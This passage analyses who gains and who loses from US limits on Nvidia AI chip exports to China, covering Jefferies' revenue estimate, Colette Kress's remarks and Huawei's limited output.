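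Both sides have money at stake. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That is roughly 10 to 13 per cent of the company's total revenue at its latest quarterly pace. American AI developers, by contrast, gain from strict limits because they get more of the scarce chips and their Chinese competitors get fewer. Huawei gains whenever any government shuts Nvidia out.

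Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the November rule would not reduce the company's revenue because other customers were waiting for the chips. If she is right, Nvidia loses little from the limits while chips are scarce. Huawei's output, adjusted for performance, is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, so it has few chips to offer a Malaysian or Brazilian buyer whom Washington turns away. Huang's warning will become more serious if Huawei solves its memory shortage and has chips to spare for export.
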